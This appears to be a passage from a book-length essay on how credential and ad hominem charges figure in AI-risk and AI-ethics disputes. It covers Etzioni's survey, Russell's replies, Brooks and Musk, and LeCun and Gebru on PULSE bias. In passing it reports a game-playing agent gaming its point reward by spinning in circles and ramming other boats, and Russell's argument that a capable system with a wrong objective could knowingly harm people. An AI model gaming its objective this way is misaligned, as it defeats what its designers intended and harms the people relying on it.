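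Watkins is gatekeeping when he advises readers not to take Yudkowsky seriously but gives them no way to judge his argument. He could say that his subject was Yudkowsky's character, and a critic may write about the character of an influential man, but his advice goes further than that. Even if Watkins is right about the fear of death, that doesn't show whether Yudkowsky's argument is sound. Someone who has lost a house to fire may worry too much about wiring, but an electrician would still have to inspect the wiring to know whether it was safe.

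Newport traces the history of the idea rather than describing its author. He writes that in the early 2000s, internet subcultures devoted to "hyper-rational thinking" began to discuss unlikely catastrophes, including a rogue AI. For years they asked what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. After ChatGPT appeared, excitement led them to assume that someone would.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Newport does not quite commit it, because he also argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. His history could also be a legitimate reason to give the community's testimony less weight. If its members became confident because they had spent years encouraging one another, their confidence is poor evidence, for the same reason that a hundred loyal students count as one opinion. This would not weaken the community's arguments.

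The history itself is doubtful. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, that machines would eventually perform most tasks and that AI "may not be that far away". The worry also predates the internet. The researcher who answered Newport's comparison with dinosaurs pointed out that the mid-twentieth-century mathematicians Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener had written about it.

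Newport also accuses Yudkowsky of gatekeeping. When the interviewer, Ezra Klein, raised critics who think AI progress is stalling, Yudkowsky said that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport took him to mean that only the original believers may take part. The same commenter thought Yudkowsky meant that people who discovered AI recently assume AI will stall if language models do, while those who have followed it for longer expect researchers to find another method. On that reading, Yudkowsky was making an argument. On Newport's reading, a man without a degree was telling other people that they lacked the seniority to disagree with him, which is open to the same objection as when a professor does it.

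### Failed predictions

Yudkowsky's past predictions are fairer grounds for criticism than his schooling, because they test directly how well he has understood AI. Some have failed. He expected AI to go from the ability of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but Collier notes that systems have spent plenty of time in between. For years he was also highly sceptical of neural networks, the technology behind every system his book discusses. Collier adds that mainstream researchers shared this view at the time and that he has since admitted the mistake. Karnofsky's longer document recalls that in the early years staff at the Institute saw a serious possibility that they would build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares also failed to foresee that systems as capable as today's language models would be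 so easy to make friendly.

These mistakes concern how fast AI would progress, which methods would work and how the resulting systems would behave, so they bear on several steps of the book's argument. Yudkowsky also urged people to take the risk seriously when very few did, and by 2016 Karnofsky credited him with being early on an important issue. None of these critics compares his successes with his failures, so they have shown that he was wrong several times, but not what share of his predictions were wrong or whether experts at the time did any better.

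Yudkowsky's record matters most when he asks readers to take his word for something. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Readers can't derive that figure from the five steps, so anyone who accepts it is relying on Yudkowsky's judgement. His past mistakes about AI are a good reason to be much less sure than he is.

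## AI researchers' replies to Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking was one of the world's most famous physicists. Both men had degrees, unlike Yudkowsky, whom critics had dismissed for lacking one. AI researchers objected that the two had made their names in other subjects, and that the entrepreneur Elon Musk had made his in business. The researchers who made this charge of epistemic trespassing had worked in AI for decades, and one of them collected data to support it.

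### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2016, disliked the news coverage of Bostrom's book and complained that Bostrom's main source for the date of human-level AI was surveys of researchers' opinions. He then organised his own survey, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) describes. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years.

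The questionnaire's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline announcing that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. The subtitle said that few of "the people who should really know" believed it was. His reasoning went roughly like this:

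1. Adding "more than 25 years" to "never" gives 92.5% of the fellows.
2. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so 92.5% of the fellows put superintelligence there.
3. Something beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat.
4. Therefore nearly all the experts think superintelligence is not a threat.

The arithmetic in the first step is correct, although it combines people who expect superintelligence with people who think it will never come. The second step only adds a label. "More than 25 years" could mean 26 years or several centuries, and one fellow commented, "Centuries most likely". The whole argument depends on the third step, and nobody asked the fellows whether they accepted it.

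Other outlets repeated the conclusion. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* summed up the experts' opinion as "Not much", although the question had not mentioned malign systems. Etzioni's view was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, and objected to people who treated it as urgent.

Researchers had for some time been answering worries about danger with estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015) lists nine replies Muehlhauser had written to critics since Bostrom's book came out, and labels each by topic. Six dealt with timelines, including an earlier reply to Etzioni.

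### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had helped to change Karnofsky's mind, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey contained no question about danger. Russell was one of the fellows who had replied to it, and he had chosen "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, he had declared superintelligence harmless, though he had been warning about it in public for two years.

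Bostrom could have given the same answer. He had written that the surveys he cited gave too little probability to late dates. He also wrote in his book that his argument did not include the claim that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence". He argued that a superintelligence could be disastrous whenever it came and that preparing for it might take a long time, so showing that it is far away does not contradict him.

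Dafoe and Russell compared the third step in Etzioni's argument to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a later article adapted from his book, Russell used the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody knows in advance how long the work will take.

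These comparisons show that a distant danger can still be a danger, but they are less convincing as a case for starting work now. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and engineers would know what they had to deflect, but in 2016 nobody knew how anyone would build a superintelligence. The best form of this objection is LeCun's complaint about debating "the sex of angels", which is about whether early work would be useful. Russell answers that one part of the problem is already visible. Engineers build AI systems to pursue a fixed objective but cannot include everything people care about in it, and a more capable system will do more damage in pursuing a wrong one. If he is right, researchers can study the problem without knowing the final design. A survey of predicted dates can't settle this disagreement about AI.

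Readers should also have been told that Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The note under the article gave only his job at Yale. His connection is a reason to check what he and Russell said about Bostrom's work. But readers don't have to trust them on their main point, since anyone can read Etzioni's question and see that it doesn't mention danger.

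### What Bostrom's own survey found

Dafoe and Russell's second claim does need checking. They wrote that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right people about danger. He had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of "the respondents" saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

Müller and Bostrom carried out the survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked some 550 people when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then told respondents to assume that it would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

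| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Mean chance of "on balance bad" | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
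| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers answered, so if "the respondents" means this group, "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Dafoe and Russell didn't mention this. Readers can't confirm their figure from the published averages. The most-cited group gave a bad or extremely bad outcome a mean chance of 21%, but the mean would be the same if six people were certain of such an outcome and the other 23 were certain it wouldn't happen. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so readers can test the claim there.

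The researchers who did not reply may have been less worried. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire" and said that any talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and pressed them by email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues did, but Müller and Bostrom admitted that such a small sample proves little. They reported this comparison only for dates, so it doesn't show whether the researchers who did not reply were less worried.

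The table also supports a better argument for Etzioni's side than the one he used. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their summary that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The Greek association and the most-cited researchers put the chance at about one in five, and the chance of existential catastrophe at 6% and 8% respectively. A critic could fairly have said that the most-cited researchers were less worried than the people at those conferences, but not that they saw no threat, because an 8% chance of existential catastrophe is an enormous risk.

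The two surveys agree on dates. The median answer in the most-cited group was an even chance of human-level machines by 2050, and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Someone who believed this would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. Müller and Bostrom also remark that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people are asked, which, if true, makes 25 years the least informative cutoff Etzioni could have chosen.

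Both sides used surveys as expert testimony. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the experts' answers should be "reason enough" to study superintelligence, while Etzioni thought his own survey showed the opposite. AI researchers know more than most people about how hard the remaining technical problems are, so their predicted dates are some evidence. They have much less experience to draw on when judging whether humans could control a superintelligence, because nobody has had one to control. Müller and Bostrom also gave a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the experts. They knew of no compelling reason to think that AI progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

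### The apology

Etzioni had illustrated his results with anonymous comments from the fellows. One called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" who saw existential threats everywhere and whose institute's role was to find them. The same fellow was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI".

Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni's article used a dispute about surveys as a pretext for an ad hominem attack on Bostrom. That is accurate about the comment but too sweeping about the whole article, because Etzioni was entitled to question where Bostrom got his dates. The insult also contains a reasonable point, that people paid to look for catastrophes have a motive to find them. Etzioni had a motive too, since he ran an institute that built AI.

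In a response dated 2 November 2016, which the magazine printed below their article, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He said he had not meant to endorse it, and that Bostrom had accepted an apology he sent by email. He also wrote that scientists should judge claims about the risk of AI by data, and that his survey had contributed unique data on the topic. But his data were about dates, and he did not withdraw the inference he had drawn from them about risk.

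In a second article for the magazine, Etzioni named events that would warn people that human-level AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and AI systems that formulate learning problems for themselves. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises the article and replies that by the time such cars and doctors were in use, engineers would already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem, and people could then argue about whether those solutions would work for more powerful systems. This is a more useful kind of disagreement, because anyone can look for Etzioni's warning signs without relying on his credentials or Bostrom's.

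### Rodney Brooks and the difficulty of building things

On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI endangered civilisation and that governments should regulate it. "I have exposure to the most cutting edge AI," he said, according to The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017), adding that he thought people should be really concerned. He was asking the governors to trust him because he had seen AI that they had not, so it was fair to ask how well he understood it.

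Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, raised the question two days later at a robotics event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports him as saying that people who gave such warnings had in common that they did not work in AI. In an interview with the news site TechCrunch, part of which appears in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, and said that Musk made the same mistake.

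Brooks argued that working in AI should matter because people who build AI systems know how hard it is to get anything to work "through product level". A laboratory demonstration has to work while its makers are watching, but a product has to keep working in strangers' homes, in conditions nobody planned for. People who see only demonstrations will therefore think the technology is more advanced than it is.

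Brooks's second reason was that outsiders judge a machine's abilities the way they judge a person's. When a person does something very well, people can usually infer a wider competence. Someone who plays Go brilliantly will also understand a question about the rules and can probably learn another board game, but a program can play at that level and be unable to do anything else. Brooks thought that people who saw AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the best human players wrongly concluded that it could do "just about anything".

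This is much better than just saying that someone lacks credentials, because Brooks identifies a specific error and explains why builders are less likely to make it. He still has to show that the people he named had made it. His interviewer objected that Musk was saying AI *was going to be* smart, whatever it could do now. Brooks replied that a regulation has no purpose unless it changes something that somebody is doing, so he wanted Musk to say what behaviour he would change. He added that self-driving Teslas were a real subject for regulation. The question about behaviour is a good one to put to anybody who demands a law, and asking it requires no credentials, but it does not answer the interviewer's objection.

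Experience building products is good evidence about the near future. Someone who has spent years getting a robot to cross a cluttered floor has reason to doubt that robots will run factories unaided within three years. Such experience is weaker evidence about the distant future, partly because the obstacles builders know best are those of current methods. Brooks made a similar point in the Econlib interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, where he said that people underestimate technology in the long run, and that writers had imagined less progress in computers over 400 years than took place in 20. In a conversation with the author Martin Ford, published by Packt, he addressed timing, as Etzioni's survey did, saying that nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect, so he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving "anytime soon".

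Researchers can be wrong about the near future too. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reports that top AI researchers had expected machines to need another decade to master Go, and that two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun called such a machine unlikely. Russell's favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his time, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

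The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what his own field will do next. Szilard was a physicist himself, so it does not show that outsiders see further than insiders, and one case can't establish how often experts make this mistake. AI has as many examples of the opposite mistake, and the caution of those who build it about dates has often been right. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) describes two periods in which researchers promised far more than they could deliver and funding or interest then collapsed.

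The difficulty of building products can also be a reason to worry. AI is hard to get right partly because systems do what their designers asked for and not what they wanted. Metz describes an OpenAI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting as many points as possible, which it did by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Engineers could fix that fault easily because it was only a game. If such faults are common and hard to foresee, the people who know most about them have special reason to fear them in a much more capable system. Brooks could reply that a system this clumsy will never become powerful enough to matter. He and Russell disagree about whether capability can grow while such faults remain, and counting products will not settle that question.

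Russell quotes Brooks as saying that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. Russell replies that the program might understand perfectly well. Greater ability does not change a program's objective, just as a self-driving car does not start refusing certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. If the designers left something that people value out of the objective, the program could know that it was destroying that thing and have no reason to stop.

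On this point, neither Russell's argument nor Brooks's depends on experience in selling robots. Russell is right that understanding a harm does not require caring about it. But he goes too far when he calls the bad outcome "inevitable", because he assumes that the best plan for reaching the machine's goal would cause trouble for humans. Brooks's remark contains the hopeful idea that a machine able to understand what people want might be built to act on it, and Russell's own research programme depends on something similar.

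### Philosophers, writers and a "fringe argument"

In March 2018 Brooks debated the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris at a private Amazon conference in Palm Springs. Harris said that a race to build AI might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Metz, who had obtained a recording, reports that Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up," and implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. This criticism is about evidence, and Harris could have answered it by saying what would change his mind, but he said he would take the remark personally if it made sense.

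According to Metz, Etzioni said from the audience that the people who took Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers rather than researchers working on AI. He said that among AI scientists, the idea that people should start worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

This was false as a description of everybody on Musk's side, and Etzioni had reason to know it, since Russell had publicly corrected him 16 months earlier. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, online by August 2015, listed researchers who had made strong statements about a near-term leap in AI or extreme risk from superintelligence. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, counted only respected scientists in industry and full professors with many highly cited papers. He did not think that rival lists of famous names were a good way to understand the dispute, but one such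 researcher is enough to disprove a claim that there are none.

Etzioni may have been right that most AI researchers did not think the problem urgent in 2018. Later surveys included direct questions about danger. Calling a position "fringe" means that few people hold it, which doesn't show that it is wrong. He also argued that AI systems were too limited for the worry to make sense. People could check that argument at the time, and they have to check it again as the systems improve.

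### The insiders on Russell's list

Russell gives his general answer to the charge in *Human Compatible* and in the article he adapted from it. He quotes Etzioni comparing people who fear AI to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and saying that "our fearful minds fill in the details" of what they do not know. Russell calls this a classic ad hominem argument. He also answers it on its own terms, saying that Hawking was "no stranger to scientific reasoning" and that Musk had funded and overseen a good deal of AI research. He considers the charge even weaker against Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates, who had all expressed concern.

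Some people on this list have more relevant expertise than others. Hawking was skilled at scientific reasoning but had no special knowledge of AI, and an investor in research may not understand it well. Minsky is the strongest case because he helped organise the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that officially began the field. Turing wrote that intelligent machines might leave humans "greatly humbled" even if people could keep them subservient by turning off the power. Wiener described the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective in 1960. These men clearly understood computers, although the warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good did not draw on experience of modern AI products.

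Some computer scientists were already worried about AI long before Bostrom's poll. Müller and Bostrom report that in 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

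Russell nevertheless concedes a good deal to Brooks in his book. He writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He became convinced only by 2013 that the subject belonged in the mainstream. In their 1995 textbook, he and Peter Norvig had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded, but they came to no firm conclusion. A critic who said in 2010 that the worried people did not work in AI would have been roughly right, but the observation was out of date by the time Brooks repeated it in 2017.

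Hawking was also a poor example for him to choose. In April 2014 Hawking signed an article about AI with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and with Russell, who co-wrote one of the field's main textbooks. The article's best-known sentence said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and the article warned that it might also be the last. The press attributed the sentence to Hawking, who did not work in AI, but Russell says that he had used it in a talk at a London art gallery the previous November.

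Naming AI researchers who worry about superintelligence rebuts the charge that none do, but adds little to the case that it is dangerous. It also has the same weakness as the doctors' "this is our lane", because it accepts that an argument deserves a hearing only when the right people make it. People who worry about AI have relied on Russell's standing in this way. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* valued his *Human Compatible* partly as an "artifact", proof from "a more domain-relevant expert" than Bostrom that top scientists took the subject seriously. That is a sensible reason for readers who cannot follow the argument to pay attention, but those who followed it in Bostrom's book and found it unconvincing should not change their minds merely because a computer scientist makes the same argument.

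Researchers with credentials also argued badly. Russell lists remarks that he had read or heard from well-known AI researchers, including the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He doesn't name the speakers, and an opponent who collects bad arguments will find some. Russell can be unfair too. When an expert report said that superhuman robots were probably not possible, he properly objected that it gave no evidence, but then suggested that the claim came from "tribalism", a guess about motives that weakened his case.

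### Musk as accuser

Musk has made the same charge against others. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live video that people who drummed up "doomsday scenarios" about AI were being "pretty irresponsible". He thought panic could delay benefits such as safer cars and better medical care. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

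Metz describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's house in November 2014 at which Zuckerberg, LeCun and others from Facebook tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong about AI risk. Musk may have learned there that Zuckerberg misunderstood something, but he did not tell the public what it was, so readers had to take his word for it. Eight days before Musk criticized Zuckerberg's understanding, Brooks had said much the same about Musk, who, like Zuckerberg, was not an AI researcher.

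In his article, Russell discussed the same exchange and gave an argument Musk could have used. Nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity, and the Chernobyl accident greatly reduced the benefits people later got from nuclear power. An AI disaster might similarly reduce the benefits Zuckerberg expected from AI in cars and medical diagnosis. Zuckerberg could have answered that argument, but when told his understanding was "limited", he could only insist that he understood.

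Musk's quarrel with LeCun in May 2024 began when Musk invited people to join xAI, his AI company, if they believed in a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth". LeCun answered that Musk claimed to want this but spread conspiracy theories on his own platform, according to Mind Matters' *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science* (2024). Musk then asked, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?" LeCun wrote, "Over 80 technical papers published since January 2022. What about you?" He added a link to his list of publications, according to Business Insider. Musk replied, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!"

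Musk's question falsely implied that LeCun had done little or no science. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. Musk had once treated him as an authority. Metz writes that a few weeks after the dinner in 2014, Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. After LeCun answered the question, Musk changed the standard from whether LeCun had done any science to whether he had done enough.

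LeCun's answer suited a question about his record, but the number of papers he has published is little evidence of their quality. The psychologist Marcus, a frequent critic of LeCun, wrote that publishing a paper "is not necessarily a sign of genuine progress" and that he could not immediately think of an important recent one by LeCun that others had validated. This challenge is more serious than Musk's because LeCun could meet it by naming a paper. The exchange had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since LeCun could have published 800 papers and still be wrong about that. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, which also mentions his awards, reports that later the same year he called the danger "complete B.S." on the grounds that current AI is dumber than a cat. That comparison, like Brooks's with an insect, is evidence about present systems.

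LeCun also wrote during the quarrel that "If you do research and don't publish, it's not science". Marcus called the claim "rather narrow-minded". It is too strict as a definition, because a secret experiment can be careful and its result true, but it makes more sense as advice to listeners. When Musk told the governors in 2017 that he had seen the most advanced AI, they had no papers to read and no way to check whether what he had seen justified his alarm. A published result would have let others examine the evidence, including those with no reason to trust Musk.

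## AI ethicists and machine-learning researchers

In June 2020, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru told Yann LeCun to listen to people who knew more than he did, four years before Elon Musk asked LeCun what science he had done. Gebru co-led Google's research team on ethical AI, and LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist. Ethicists are more often told that they don't understand the technology themselves, and Gebru has both made this charge and faced it.

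The quarrel began with PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a heavily pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. On 19 June, someone posted on Twitter a link to a demonstration of the program. The next day another user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

The pixelated picture no longer contains the original face, so PULSE has to invent one. At the largest setting that Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) describe in *PULSE*, the program enlarges a picture from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for every one it receives. It searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that shrinks back to roughly the same pixelated picture. Many different faces meet that condition, including the white man's.

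On 21 June LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He attributed the all-white results to the network's training data, which mainly contained pictures of white people, and wrote that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone "look African". Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes Gebru's reply: "I'm sick of this framing. Tired of it." She added, "Listen to us. You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

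### Why the program produced a white man

LeCun's explanation does well on the evidence about PULSE itself. In a revised version of their paper, Menon and colleagues checked four possible causes.

| Possible cause | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN keeps faces of people of colour in a region that PULSE does not search | Searching regions of different sizes | No apparent effect |
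| PULSE finds no matching face at all for some groups | Counting successes on 100 photographs per group | 79.2% for Black faces, 83.4% for white, 90.2% for Latino; not the main cause |
| Suitable faces exist but the search misses them | Starting from many random points | No apparent effect |
| StyleGAN mostly makes white faces | Sampling its output and citing another team's count | 72.6% white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black, 3.4% Indian |

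Only the last explanation survived. StyleGAN learned what faces look like from photographs, so this supports LeCun.

The training data may not have been the only cause, though. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, a 2020 paper, reports that PULSE changed the apparent race of 76.4% of the artificial Black faces it was given, 34.3% of the Asian ones and 0.5% of the white ones. A program that favours whatever is typical can exaggerate a majority in its training data until its output almost always matches that majority.

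Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 training photographs show light skin, scored 0, and 30 show dark skin, scored 1, and that a pixelated picture gives no clue which it is. Three programs trained on this same data can give different results. One that minimises squared error will output the mean, 0.3. One that minimises absolute error will output the median, 0, so every face comes out light. One that picks at random among the photographs will produce dark skin 30% of the time. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of the researchers who answered LeCun on Twitter, used the same two error measures to argue that bias also comes from algorithmic choices. His general point holds, although he expected absolute error to produce more Black faces, which is the reverse of what happens in this simple case.

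Later experiments support it too. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, compared five methods, including PULSE, using one racially balanced set of training faces and one with the skewed mix common in large collections. The skewed data made most of the methods less fair. One method was the fairest with balanced data and the least fair with skewed data, while another, Posterior Sampling, hardly changed. None passed the study's statistical tests of fairness. The data therefore matter a great deal, but how much depends on the method. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) also blames PULSE's algorithm, but on the weaker evidence of how several reconstructions looked.

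Other critics focused on decisions that people make before and after training, including how to evaluate a system and what to build. Menon and his co-authors had asked 40 people to rate pictures for quality from 1 to 5, and PULSE averaged 3.60 against 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs. Because the ratings were about how good the pictures looked, a program that turned every Black face white could have scored just as well. Fabian Offert asked why the Duke team had worked on faces at all, when the university's press release said the technique could sharpen images from microscopy and astronomy.

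They also argued about who should deal with bias. LeCun thought engineers should, more than researchers, because bias does more harm in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Hector Palacios replied that engineers get their methods from researchers, who should at least show how biased those methods are.

On 22 June LeCun posted a 17-tweet thread denying that he had said bias comes *only* from data. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. He still thought data were the main cause in modern systems, which learn their own features. That left much less to disagree about. Gebru had said in a tutorial that month that fairness "is about society as well", and LeCun's list did not include the question of whether to build a system at all.

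### "Listen to us"

Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, collected the exchange for The Gradient in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020). Gebru argued in her reply that dataset bias cannot account for all the harm, but she also made a credential charge, that LeCun should defer to scholars of the subject. She wrote that people like him "assume they're experts in everything" and should "just listen".

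LeCun had helped to invent the technology and had the knowledge to explain why a network that learns from white faces produces white faces. His Turing Award for neural networks didn't show that he knew how biased systems hurt people, and Gebru had the better claim to expertise on that subject. But he was also giving an argument that nobody had to accept on his authority, because anyone with enough photographs from Senegal could test his prediction.

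Gebru named an error that LeCun's sentence only suggested. "Biased when data is biased" allows for other causes, but a reader could easily miss that, and LeCun had a very large audience. Her reply fairly corrected the impression his tweet gave, but it did not justify rejecting his account of PULSE, because she said nothing about PULSE and the Duke team's tests mostly supported him.

She also asked him to listen "for once" to "people from marginalized communities". Such people may know better than a Facebook executive what it is like to live with a system that misreads their faces. Their testimony is useful evidence about harm, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside StyleGAN, just as removing bullets from patients doesn't show a doctor which gun law works.

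Her impatience is defensible. An expert who has already published an argument does not have to repeat it in every tweet, and Gebru told LeCun where to find hers. He was president of a conference where the sociologist Ruha Benjamin had made similar points that spring. A VentureBeat opinion column critical of LeCun noted that he never appeared to engage with Gebru's research. Devin Guillory, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained that LeCun had given a "tweetorial" to an expert without refuting her points or asking about them. LeCun ended the thread by asking for discussion in a "non-emotional and rational manner", a remark about her tone that did not address bias. Gebru answered that she had "better things to do than this".

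Bystanders were cruder, with one telling LeCun that he had taken "a position that is not rightfully yours". Another said that if anyone was an expert on bias in machine learning, it was "Turing Award winner" LeCun. The more useful replies included reasons. Yoav Goldberg wrote that a system can amplify a small bias in its data, and Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that LeCun's remedy, showing the network each group equally often, was "also an algorithmic choice".

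LeCun said on 25 June that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that the way he had communicated had become the story. She replied that this had happened because it fitted "a pattern of marginalization". Three days later he left Twitter, asking people to stop attacking her. Meanwhile, the Duke team added to its paper a "model card", a standard summary of how well a system works for different groups. Gebru had helped introduce model cards in 2019.

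### The charge that ethicists are not technical

In a comment on Synced's report of the quarrel, one reader wrote that LeCun was improving the technology while Gebru "seems only interested in pointing out the flaws". A more general version of this charge is that AI ethics deals with "non-technical" problems that are irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives this claim as an example of how criticism between the fields turns into oversimplification.

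The charge is false when applied to Gebru. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford, worked on audio hardware at Apple, and earned her doctorate in Stanford's AI laboratory under Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision. For her doctoral research, she and her colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the make and model of cars in 50 million Google Street View images, then used the results to estimate the income and voting patterns of neighbourhoods.

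Her best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018), written with Joy Buolamwini, also made a technical contribution by measuring a fault that manufacturers had missed or had not mentioned. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. According to VentureBeat, the study played a major role in the decisions of Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to halt or end sales of facial recognition to police.

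Gebru's training is enough to refute the charge that she lacks credentials, but it doesn't show that she was right about any particular system, and it doesn't help colleagues without such training. If Benjamin, a sociologist, made a claim about the inner workings of a network, a critic could reasonably ask how she knew, but if the claim were about what police departments do with face recognition, it would make more sense to ask the engineers how they knew. Benjamin has made a credential charge of her own, telling LeCun's conference that "computational depth without historic or sociological depth is superficial learning". Like any other credential charge, hers needs to be supported by an example, in this case a mistake that somebody made because they didn't know the history.

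### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

In the autumn of 2020, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They reviewed research on large language models, the kind of AI system that now runs chatbots. They argued that training these models used a lot of energy, that the training text was too vast for anyone to check and over-represented dominant views, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" strings together likely sequences of words without reference to what they mean.

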